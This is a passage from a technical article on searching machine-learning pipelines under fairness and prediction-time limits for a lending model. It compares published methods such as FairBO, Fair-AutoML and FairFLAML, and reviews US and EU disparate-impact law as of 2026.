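In step 2, the method predicts the bound from data it has already used to shape the candidate, so the prediction tends to be too optimistic. The 2025 paper therefore inflates the predicted bound. Under a tight limit of 0.035 with 99% confidence, little inflation made the method more likely to return no solution. Too much inflation can lower performance by making the candidate more conservative than necessary. The amount of inflation doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from the reserved data alone.

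The guarantee takes a lot of data. This table assumes a limit of 0.05, 95% confidence and true positive rates near 0.8:

| People who would repay, per group | Standard error | Largest measured gap that passes | Chance that a true gap of 0.02 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | none | 0% |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 50% |
| 3,200 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 91% |

With 100 people per group, even a fair pipeline with a measured gap of zero fails, because the sample is too small to show that the true gap is below 0.05. The lender can collect more data, accept less confidence or choose a looser limit, but it should decide before seeing the result.

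If the winning pipeline fails and the engineers keep testing others on the same reserved data, that data gradually becomes a second validation set. If each test has a 5% risk of wrongly passing a pipeline exactly at the limit, testing twenty such pipelines would carry about a 64% risk of at least one wrong pass, assuming independent errors. Engineers who want to test five finalists can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing 1% for each.

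Reserving data leaves less for training and tuning. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which holding out an additional set to choose the winner made the chosen models worse. A final fairness test accepts or rejects a winner that the search has already chosen, but it also leaves less data for training and tuning. When data is scarce, the split should at least keep each group's share the same in every part, so that the test set doesn't end up with almost no one from a small group.

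### When the applicants change

Confidence bounds are valid only if future applicants resemble the people in the data. A recession or a new advertising campaign can change that, and such changes affect some fairness measures more than others. The difference in repayment between the age groups was 0.20, which gave Pipeline A a difference in approval rates of 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. If a recession widened the repayment difference to 0.25 and the pipeline's true and false positive rates stayed the same, the difference in approval rates would grow to about 0.14, but the equal opportunity difference would still be zero.

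The lender therefore needs to keep measuring after deployment. It can monitor approval rates immediately, but it may wait months or years to learn who repaid. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* monitors fairness with CUSUM (cumulative sum). In a simple version, the lender subtracts 0.05 from each month's gap and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it would go negative. With an alarm level of 0.06, a single month with a gap of 0.09 doesn't trigger the alarm, but three consecutive months at 0.07 do. With two groups, it is better to monitor the signed difference in each direction separately than the absolute gap, because chance errors then tend to cancel out over time. The paper tested its monitoring on a simulated shift, so we don't yet know how well it works on real changes.

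Prediction time is much easier to recheck than fairness. A search can select a pipeline that happened to run fast in a brief timing test, but the engineers can quickly time the finalists again, as often as needed. They can even reuse one applicant's record a thousand times to measure speed. Rechecking fairness requires data on more people, and another 3,000 borrowers who have repaid may take years to accumulate. Speed can also change after deployment, for example after a software update or when a nearest-neighbour model receives more training rows, but the engineers can repeat the timing test after each change, before any applicant is affected.

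## Can tuning replace methods built to reduce bias?

A constrained search narrows a fairness gap by choosing among ordinary pipelines. The lender could instead use a method built specifically to reduce bias, or add one to the search. In published tests, tuning alone often comes close to these methods when the gap is limited to 0.05 or 0.1, but it can fail completely when the limit is 0.01.

### Before, during or after training

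Pre-processing methods change the data before training. One of them, reweighing, makes some training rows count more than others so that group and outcome are no longer related. In the lending example, 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones would repay, which is 70% overall if the groups are equally large. Reweighing then gives younger applicants who repaid a weight of 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 and older ones who repaid a weight of 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and weights those who defaulted in the same way. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 70%.

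In-processing methods change how the model is trained. Adversarial debiasing, for example, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is accurate. Many of these methods suit only one kind of model. Perrone and colleagues give the example of fair empirical risk minimisation (FERM), which works only for kernel machines, such as support vector machines, and only for equal opportunity.

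Post-processing methods leave the model alone and adjust its decisions, usually by giving each group its own cut-off.

None of the three is reliably best. Weerts and colleagues note that little guidance exists on how to choose between such methods or when each is appropriate.

### Why ordinary settings affect the gap

Perrone and colleagues studied which hyperparameters most affect fairness. For each kind of model and dataset, they collected 1,000 results from random search and estimated how much each hyperparameter affected the statistical parity difference. The hyperparameters that control regularisation tended to matter most. In random forests this was the maximum depth of the trees, and in linear models it was the strength of the penalty on large weights. When they fixed the most important hyperparameter at its default, fewer random configurations on the Adult census data met the fairness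 limit.

They conjecture that regularisation makes a model less able to tell the groups apart. Suppose a linear model approves everyone with a score of at least zero and adds $w_S$ points for being older, and that age is unrelated to the other columns. The gap in approval rates then satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le P(-w_S \le \text{score} < 0 \mid \text{younger})$$

The right-hand side is the share of younger applicants whom the model refuses but would approve if they were older. If this is 11%, the gap is at most 0.11. Stronger regularisation lowers $w_S$ and the weights on proxies, which are columns that correlate with age.

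However, a smaller $w_S$ doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. If regularisation halves every weight, it also halves every score, so the same people stay on each side of zero and the gap doesn't change. To narrow the gap, regularisation must shrink the weights on age and its proxies more than the other weights, or push nearly all the scores to the same side of zero. In the extreme, the second option gives every applicant the same decision, so the engineers still need to check accuracy.

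Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, tested how well a model's settings predict its fairness gap, using five kinds of model and four datasets. They measured the gap as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The best predictors, built from decision trees, explained at least 95% of the variation in 40% of cases, and half or less in only 6.7%. This supports using such a predictor as a surrogate when searching for fair settings. But the settings came from a search for very fair and very unfair models, and such a wide spread makes it easier to explain a large share of the variation.

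The relationship was much less stable over time. When Robles Herrera and colleagues learned it from 2014 census data and applied it to 2015, predictions were highly accurate in only 20% of cases. Those cases involved logistic regression or discriminant analysis, with sex as the protected attribute. A lender that retrains its model each year may therefore need to retune it as well, because the previous year's settings may no longer keep the gap small.

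### Tuning against specialised methods

Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO, their constrained search, with five specialised methods. All used linear models with a limit of 0.1 on the statistical parity difference, and each method got 100 tuning trials. The table shows the validation error of the best model that met the limit:

| Method | What it changes | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
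| FERM | Training | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| FairBO | Settings only | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE | Data | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Zafar's method | Training | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| FERM pre-processing | Data | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |

FERM was best on all three datasets, but FairBO was close behind. On German Credit, the difference of 0.011 amounts to about three of the 300 people in the validation set. The two methods' margins of error overlap on German Credit and Adult, but not on COMPAS. SMOTE, which here means removing the group column and rebalancing the data, was nearly as good as FairBO on Adult.

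Some of the methods compared with FairBO performed poorly. Adversarial debiasing had an error of 0.237 on Adult, the same as a model that predicts the majority class for everyone. The specialised in-processing methods also tended to produce models with smaller gaps than the limit required, which may have reduced their accuracy. FairBO could accept models with gaps up to the limit.

Tuning can also improve the specialised methods. Zafar's method, which constrains a linear model during training, and adversarial debiasing were both sensitive to their settings. Perrone and colleagues tuned these settings under the same limit of 0.1 and found more accurate fair models. FairBO tended to find them in fewer trials than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The paper shows these gains only as curves.

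A larger comparison also favours tuning, although it uses a different test of success. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, built Fair-AutoML, which starts from an existing unfair model and searches for better settings and data preparation for the same kind of model. It minimises

$$\beta \cdot \text{bias} + (1-\beta)(1-\text{accuracy})$$

and chooses the weight $\beta$ automatically. The starting weight is the one at which the original model scores the same as a model that always predicts the majority class. For instance, if the original has an accuracy of 0.85 and a bias of 0.18, and the majority class makes up 76% of the data, $\beta$ starts at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 0.33. Each time the search finds a model that beats the constant one, it raises $\beta$ by 0.05 to put more pressure on bias. If it then fails too many times in a row, it takes back the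 last increase and keeps that weight.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 16 models from the data science site Kaggle, using four fairness measures, giving 64 cases. They counted a model as repaired if it offered a better trade-off than replacing some of the original predictions at random. Fair-AutoML repaired 60 cases, compared with 28 for ordinary Auto-Sklearn. Six existing bias-reduction methods repaired between 23 and 44 each, and their results varied widely. A post-processing method for equalised odds repaired every case on the Adult data and none on the bank-marketing data.

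A repaired model may still break a fixed fairness limit or lose a lot of accuracy. On data about Titanic passengers, with sex as the protected attribute, three of the four versions of Fair-AutoML lowered a random forest's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Which method is better can also depend on the limit. With decision trees on Adult, Fair-AutoML had an accuracy of 84.7% and an equal opportunity difference of 0.036, while Parfait-ML, another method that tunes settings, had 81.7% and 0.002. Fair-AutoML is therefore better under a limit of 0.05, since both methods meet it and Fair-AutoML is more accurate, but only Parfait-ML meets a limit of 0.01.

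Fair-AutoML's searches took about an hour each, but they relied on extensive preparation. Nguyen and colleagues collected 231 datasets and describe running ten one-hour searches for each combination of dataset, protected attribute and kind of model. That comes to at least 2,310 hours of searching per kind of model. For a new dataset, the system finds the stored dataset closest in numbers of rows and columns, and searches only the range of settings that worked there. It adds the differences in rows and columns without rescaling them, so the number of rows will usually decide the match.

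### Bias reduction as a step in the search

A search can include bias reduction as an option, so the lender doesn't have to choose between tuning and a specialised method. IBM's open-source library Lale, for example, offers bias-reduction methods as pipeline steps that a search can select. Adding such a step enlarges the search space. A step with three options would triple the 6,776 combinations in the Home Credit experiment to 20,328, before counting the step's own settings.

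Longer training can slow a search more than the number of combinations does. Wu and Wang (2021), in *FairAutoML*, combined ordinary tuning with exponentiated gradient, a method that retrains a model repeatedly with different weights on its errors. This made some trials take 10 to 100 times as long. If an ordinary trial takes 18 seconds, 200 fit in an hour, but only four fit if each takes 50 times as long.

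Wu and Wang first tested whether bias-reduction methods were necessary. They ran four-hour searches on the bank-marketing data, some with ordinary tuning alone and some that also trained a bias-reduced version of every candidate. With a limit of 0.01 on statistical parity, tuning alone across seven kinds of model found some fair models, but they all predicted very badly. Tuning only XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, found no fair model. With bias reduction, both the seven-model search and the XGBoost search found fair models with reasonable accuracy.

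Their system, FairFLAML, therefore applies bias reduction selectively. It picks the most accurate untreated candidate that breaks the limit, and retrains it with bias reduction only if two conditions hold:

1. Bias reduction currently looks like a cheaper way than further tuning to improve on the best fair model.
2. The candidate's expected error after treatment is lower than that of the best fair model so far.

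Suppose a candidate has an error of 0.090 and bias reduction has raised the error of earlier candidates by 0.004 on average. The system then expects an error of 0.094 after bias reduction. If the best fair model has an error of 0.093, the system skips bias reduction for this candidate and continues tuning. In some circumstances it uses a more optimistic estimate. If the system wrongly favours bias reduction or tuning, its estimate of the resources needed for further progress that way rises until it switches to the other.

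Wu and Wang compared this with tuning alone, with treating every candidate, and with making treatment a yes-or-no hyperparameter. These are the errors of the best fair models in one illustrative run per dataset:

| Dataset | Tuning alone | Treat every candidate | Yes-or-no setting | Treat selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.213 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Bank marketing | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
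| COMPAS | 0.344 | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Medical spending | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.134 | 0.131 |

In these runs, selective treatment improved on tuning alone by 0.016 on COMPAS and by 0.004 or less elsewhere. The other two approaches spent most of their time on treatments that didn't improve the best fair model. Across the full set of one-hour tests, with limits of 0.05 and 0.01, FairFLAML usually had a clear advantage, especially under the stricter limit. On the medical data, tuning XGBoost alone did nearly as well at 0.05, but at 0.01 it sometimes found no fair model.

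FairBO did much worse than FairFLAML in these tests, but it also did worse than the tuning-only version of FairFLAML, which has no bias reduction. Wu and Wang attribute this partly to FairBO ignoring how long each candidate takes to train. Comparing FairFLAML with its tuning-only version therefore gives better evidence of what bias reduction adds.

They also tried tuning for half of the available time and then treating the resulting models for bias, starting with the most accurate. This worked well only with a large time budget. The most accurate model before treatment may not be the most accurate afterwards, so the second half of the time can be spent on models that turn out badly.

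Exponentiated gradient produces a collection of models and makes its decisions partly at random, so a lender using it could approve an applicant on one request and refuse the same applicant on the next. The lender also has to store the whole collection, and prediction takes longer if the software runs every model for each applicant. The search should therefore time the treated pipeline, which may exceed the 10 ms limit even if the original met it.

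### Letting a language model choose the method

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to help people who don't know which method to pick. A user uploads a dataset, and the system examines it for missing values, correlations and possible sources of bias. The language model then suggests which attributes are sensitive, what to predict, which fairness measure to use and how to reduce bias. The user can override each suggestion. The system then trains a model with the chosen method and tunes it towards the user's fairness limit.

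Dai and colleagues tested the system on Adult and a dataset of law students, with a limit of 0.05 on the fairness gap and a tolerance of 0.01. They ran it with five language models from 2024 and early 2025, using either adversarial training or constrained learning, for demographic parity and equalised odds. All 40 resulting gaps were below 0.06, but 23 were above 0.05. A lender with a strict limit of 0.05 would have to reject more than half of the trained models or set the system's target lower.

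On Adult with demographic parity, constrained learning gave accuracies of 84.2% to 84.4%, whichever language model ran the system, while adversarial training gave 81.8% to 83.9%. On the law data, most accuracies were close to 90%, but one run with adversarial training fell to 72.5%. If about nine in ten of the students passed the bar exam, predicting a pass for everyone would be about as accurate as most of these models.

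Since the tests fixed the bias-reduction method in advance, they don't measure whether a language model chooses well between methods. Dai and colleagues also don't report how long the searches took or how many models they trained, so it is unclear whether FairAgent needs less computation than trying several methods in an ordinary search.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

Group-specific cut-offs let the lender adjust each group's approval rate separately, which ordinary tuning does not. Pipeline A approved 61% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. If the lender lowers the cut-off for younger applicants until it approves 56% of them, the difference in approval rates falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Using separate cut-offs adds almost nothing to prediction time.

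The change also affects other fairness measures, though. Suppose half of the newly approved younger applicants would repay. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rate then rises from 72% to 77% for younger applicants and stays at 72% for older ones. Among applicants who would default, the rate for younger applicants rises from 17% to 24.5%. A satisfied equalised odds exactly before the change, but its approval rates now differ between the age groups by 0.05 among those who would repay and 0.075 among those who would default.

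Perrone and colleagues point out that adjusting cut-offs after training can give a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than accounting for fairness earlier. Wu and Wang found that a cut-off method worked well inside FairFLAML, but exponentiated gradient was the best of the three methods they tried. Including the adjustment in each trial lets the search compare pipelines by their accuracy after the change, which is what matters to the lender.

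Unlike tuning or exponentiated gradient, separate cut-offs need each applicant's group as an input at decision time, which is the main practical obstacle to using them. A lender that doesn't ask applicants for their ethnicity, or isn't allowed to use it in decisions, should therefore leave separate cut-offs out of the search space. Otherwise the search could return a pipeline that meets the fairness and prediction-time limits in testing but that the lender can't use on real applications.

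## Who should set the limits, and does meeting them satisfy the law?

People have to choose the fairness limit that the software enforces. Before the lender's search starts, someone must decide whether to build the model at all, which groups to compare, which rate to compare them on and how large a gap to accept. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated. The law doesn't specify these choices either. As of December 2026, none of the main US or EU rules sets a numerical gap that a search could adopt to guarantee compliance.

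### Choices that the search can't make

It is often hard to anticipate which groups a system will fail, and categories such as race and gender are hard to measure. The right fairness measure depends on why the groups differ and how a wrong decision harms the people affected. The data can't show either. Arrest records, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and the records alone can't separate the two.

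A pipeline can also meet a limit without helping anyone. Suppose a pipeline approves 72% of the older applicants who would repay and 60% of the younger ones. Under a limit of 0.05 on the equal opportunity difference, the search might return one that approves 65% and 60%. The gap is seven points smaller, but younger applicants get no more loans than before. Engineers can guard against this by adding a second limit, such as a minimum approval rate for younger applicants who would repay. Weerts and colleagues repeat a more extreme example, in which an employer equalises interview rates by inviting the least qualified women, who are then unlikely to reach the next round.

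Some of the most important decisions come before any modelling, and a pipeline search under limits doesn't cover them. A city can use machine learning to look for fraud in welfare claims, or to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't claimed it. A court worried about false positives in predictions of reoffending could adjust the model, or it could send the people it flags to a community programme instead of jail.

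Software that labels a pipeline fair may give users false assurance, leading them to trust the pipeline more and examine it less. They may also ignore problems that the software doesn't handle, such as gaps between combinations of groups. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend the name "fairness-aware AutoML" over "fair AutoML", and ask researchers to state clearly that work on constrained optimisation is not fairness research. The studies they list used between one and four datasets each, and a good result on the COMPAS data can't be tied to any improvement in criminal justice. The experiments with FairBO and ADMM are therefore evidence about search methods, and don't show that either would make lending or sentencing fairer.

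### The case for writing a limit down

A search for accuracy alone can select a pipeline with a gap of any size between groups, so leaving out the limit is still a choice. A written limit specifies the groups, the formula and the largest gap allowed, which makes it much easier to test than a general promise to treat applicants fairly. An auditor can recompute the gap, and a regulator or a refused applicant can argue that a limit of 0.05 is too loose or that the lender compared the wrong groups.

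Weerts and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that choosing a measure is difficult in all machine learning, and that an imperfect measure is often better than none. But they reject the idea that meeting a limit is enough.

The people who answer for the lending decisions should therefore set the limit, after hearing from lawyers and the groups affected. Engineers should use the trade-off curve to show them how much accuracy would be lost under each possible limit. Recording who chose the limit and why also helps later teams tell whether it was chosen carefully or arbitrarily.

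### What the software should tell its users

Weerts and colleagues give designers of AutoML systems eight guidelines:

- State the system's assumptions and limitations, including that meeting a fairness measure cannot guarantee a fair system.
- Help users find causes of harm outside the model, for example with checklists and records of where the data came from.
- Add deliberate friction, so that users stop and think before accepting the suggested pipeline.
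- Warn users when a group is too small to support a conclusion about fairness.
- Go beyond single measures, and discourage users from enforcing equal approval rates without studying how the data arose.
- Document why the search space includes some methods and leaves out others.
- Test the system on realistic problems, with the context that a real user would face.
- Make searches fast enough for users to revise their choices and try again.

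Most tools fall short of this, at least in hiring. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on AutoML in human resources, Narayanan (2025) examined eight tools, including AutoGluon, FLAML and DataRobot. Few warned users about bias or showed gaps between groups. Most didn't let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings, and they did little to reveal proxies such as postcodes.

The thesis proposes judging tools on contracts and user training, interface design, the organisation of information, support for human control, and accountability. In practice, an HR manager would see the gaps in an interactive display and could override the system and produce an audit report afterwards. Narayanan reached these findings partly by simulating how a non-expert would work through each tool. That can reveal a missing feature, but it doesn't show that HR managers would choose fairer models if they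 had that feature.

### How a time limit can change fairness

A limit on prediction time can exclude fairer pipelines, though engineers usually think of it as a technical matter. No published experiment seems to have tested this effect, so the following argument uses invented numbers.

Suppose the lender limits the equal opportunity difference to 0.05 and prediction time to 10 ms. Younger applicants have short credit histories, so their rent payments are the best evidence that they will repay. Fetching the rent record takes 5 ms.

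| | Without rent records | With rent records |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| Older applicants approved, among those who would repay | 75% | 75% |
| Younger applicants approved, among those who would repay | 71% | 74% |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Time per prediction | 7 ms | 12 ms |

The search returns the pipeline without rent records. Because it meets both limits, nobody has a reason to look further. But for every 1,000 younger applicants who would repay, it refuses 30 more than the slower pipeline would. No applicant would notice the slower pipeline's extra 5 ms. If an engineer chose the 10 ms limit because it was a round number, the engineer unknowingly made a decision about fairness.

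A tight time limit may also force the search towards small models. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model that is too simple may fit the majority well but fit minority groups poorly. A time limit can also improve fairness if it excludes a slow ensemble with a wide gap, like pipeline A in the lending example.

Engineers can test whether the prediction-time limit widens the fairness gap by repeating the search with a looser limit and comparing the gaps. If the gap shrinks, whoever set the fairness limit should help decide whether faster predictions justify the larger gap. Liu and colleagues varied the time limit in their Home Credit test but did not compare the resulting fairness gaps.

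### United States: hiring

The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, is the closest thing to a legal threshold. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a violation of the rule as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then defend its selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job.

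Passing the 80% test doesn't guarantee compliance, because the guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant. If an employer selects 50% of 5,000 men and 45% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but the difference is about five times its standard error. Conversely, selecting 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women gives a ratio of 0.70, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

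The guidelines are also not binding in the way a statute is. The EEOC says it can issue binding rules under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The guidelines apply only to employment, so a lender that adopts the 80% rule is using a threshold from another field.

Federal policy has since turned against the idea behind the rule, disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards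 decisions based on race. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, but they would remain in effect until January 2027. The rescission would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines.

Title VII itself has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends that liability in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that under it any screening tool is rightly judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

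Title VII also prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so a hiring pipeline cannot use cut-offs specific to those groups.

### United States: lending

The change in lending went further because it altered a binding regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July.

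Its future is uncertain because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case.

Lenders' remaining exposure to disparate-impact claims depends on the type of loan and the state. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face these claims under the Fair Housing Act, whereas the federal change matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws also still apply, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders. Under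 such laws, whether a practice is legal generally depends on whether it has a disproportionate effect and a good enough justification, not on whether the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit.

A law can require bias to be measured without setting a pass mark. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the selection-rate ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio.

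### European Union

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Other articles require human oversight and monitoring after release. None of these articles specifies a fairness measure or a maximum gap.

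As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to credit and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A provider should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

Checking for bias may require sensitive data that EU law otherwise restricts, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not in this category, so the lender doesn't need the exception to compare age groups, although ordinary data protection law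 still applies.

Under EU discrimination law, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts and colleagues note that courts interpret this test in context, which makes it hard to set a limit in advance.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A constrained search may be more useful as a source of evidence than as proof of compliance. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, which is the kind of alternative a constrained search is designed to find.

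Suppose an employer's model selects 30% of men and 21% of women for interviews, a ratio of 0.70, with an AUROC of 0.760. A search under a fairness limit finds a pipeline that selects 28% and 24%, a ratio of 0.86, with an AUROC of 0.758. If the figures for both models come from a test set, they are some evidence that the employer could reduce the disparity with little loss of AUROC. The employer could run this search itself before choosing a model.

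Whether the two pipelines are "equally effective" is harder to establish. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for the change then runs from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.007, so the data neither show a real loss nor rule one out. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve such doubts in the employer's favour, because in its view the plaintiff can't rely on evidence that is reasonably debatable. It also holds that the alternative must match the original on cost and other burdens, so a fairer pipeline that needs a faster server might fail.

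The same opinion contains a more basic objection. It treats even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, and an opponent could say the same of a search that limits a racial gap. The reply is that Title VII itself refers to alternatives with less disparate impact, which nobody can identify without comparing effects on different groups. Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion test after seeing the results by race, but it accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. A limit set before the search looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, but courts have not settled how this applies to pipeline search.

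A search that finds no alternative is only weak evidence that none exists, because another search space might contain one. The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues wouldn't rule that out, since it covers only random retraining of one procedure. Plaintiffs also rarely have the applicant data needed to run their own search.

The company's search creates a record that plaintiffs may later obtain. If that record contains a fairer pipeline of similar accuracy, the company will have to explain why it didn't use it. Some companies may therefore prefer not to search. Companies that do search should write down, at the time, why they rejected each fairer candidate, along with its accuracy, prediction time and running cost.
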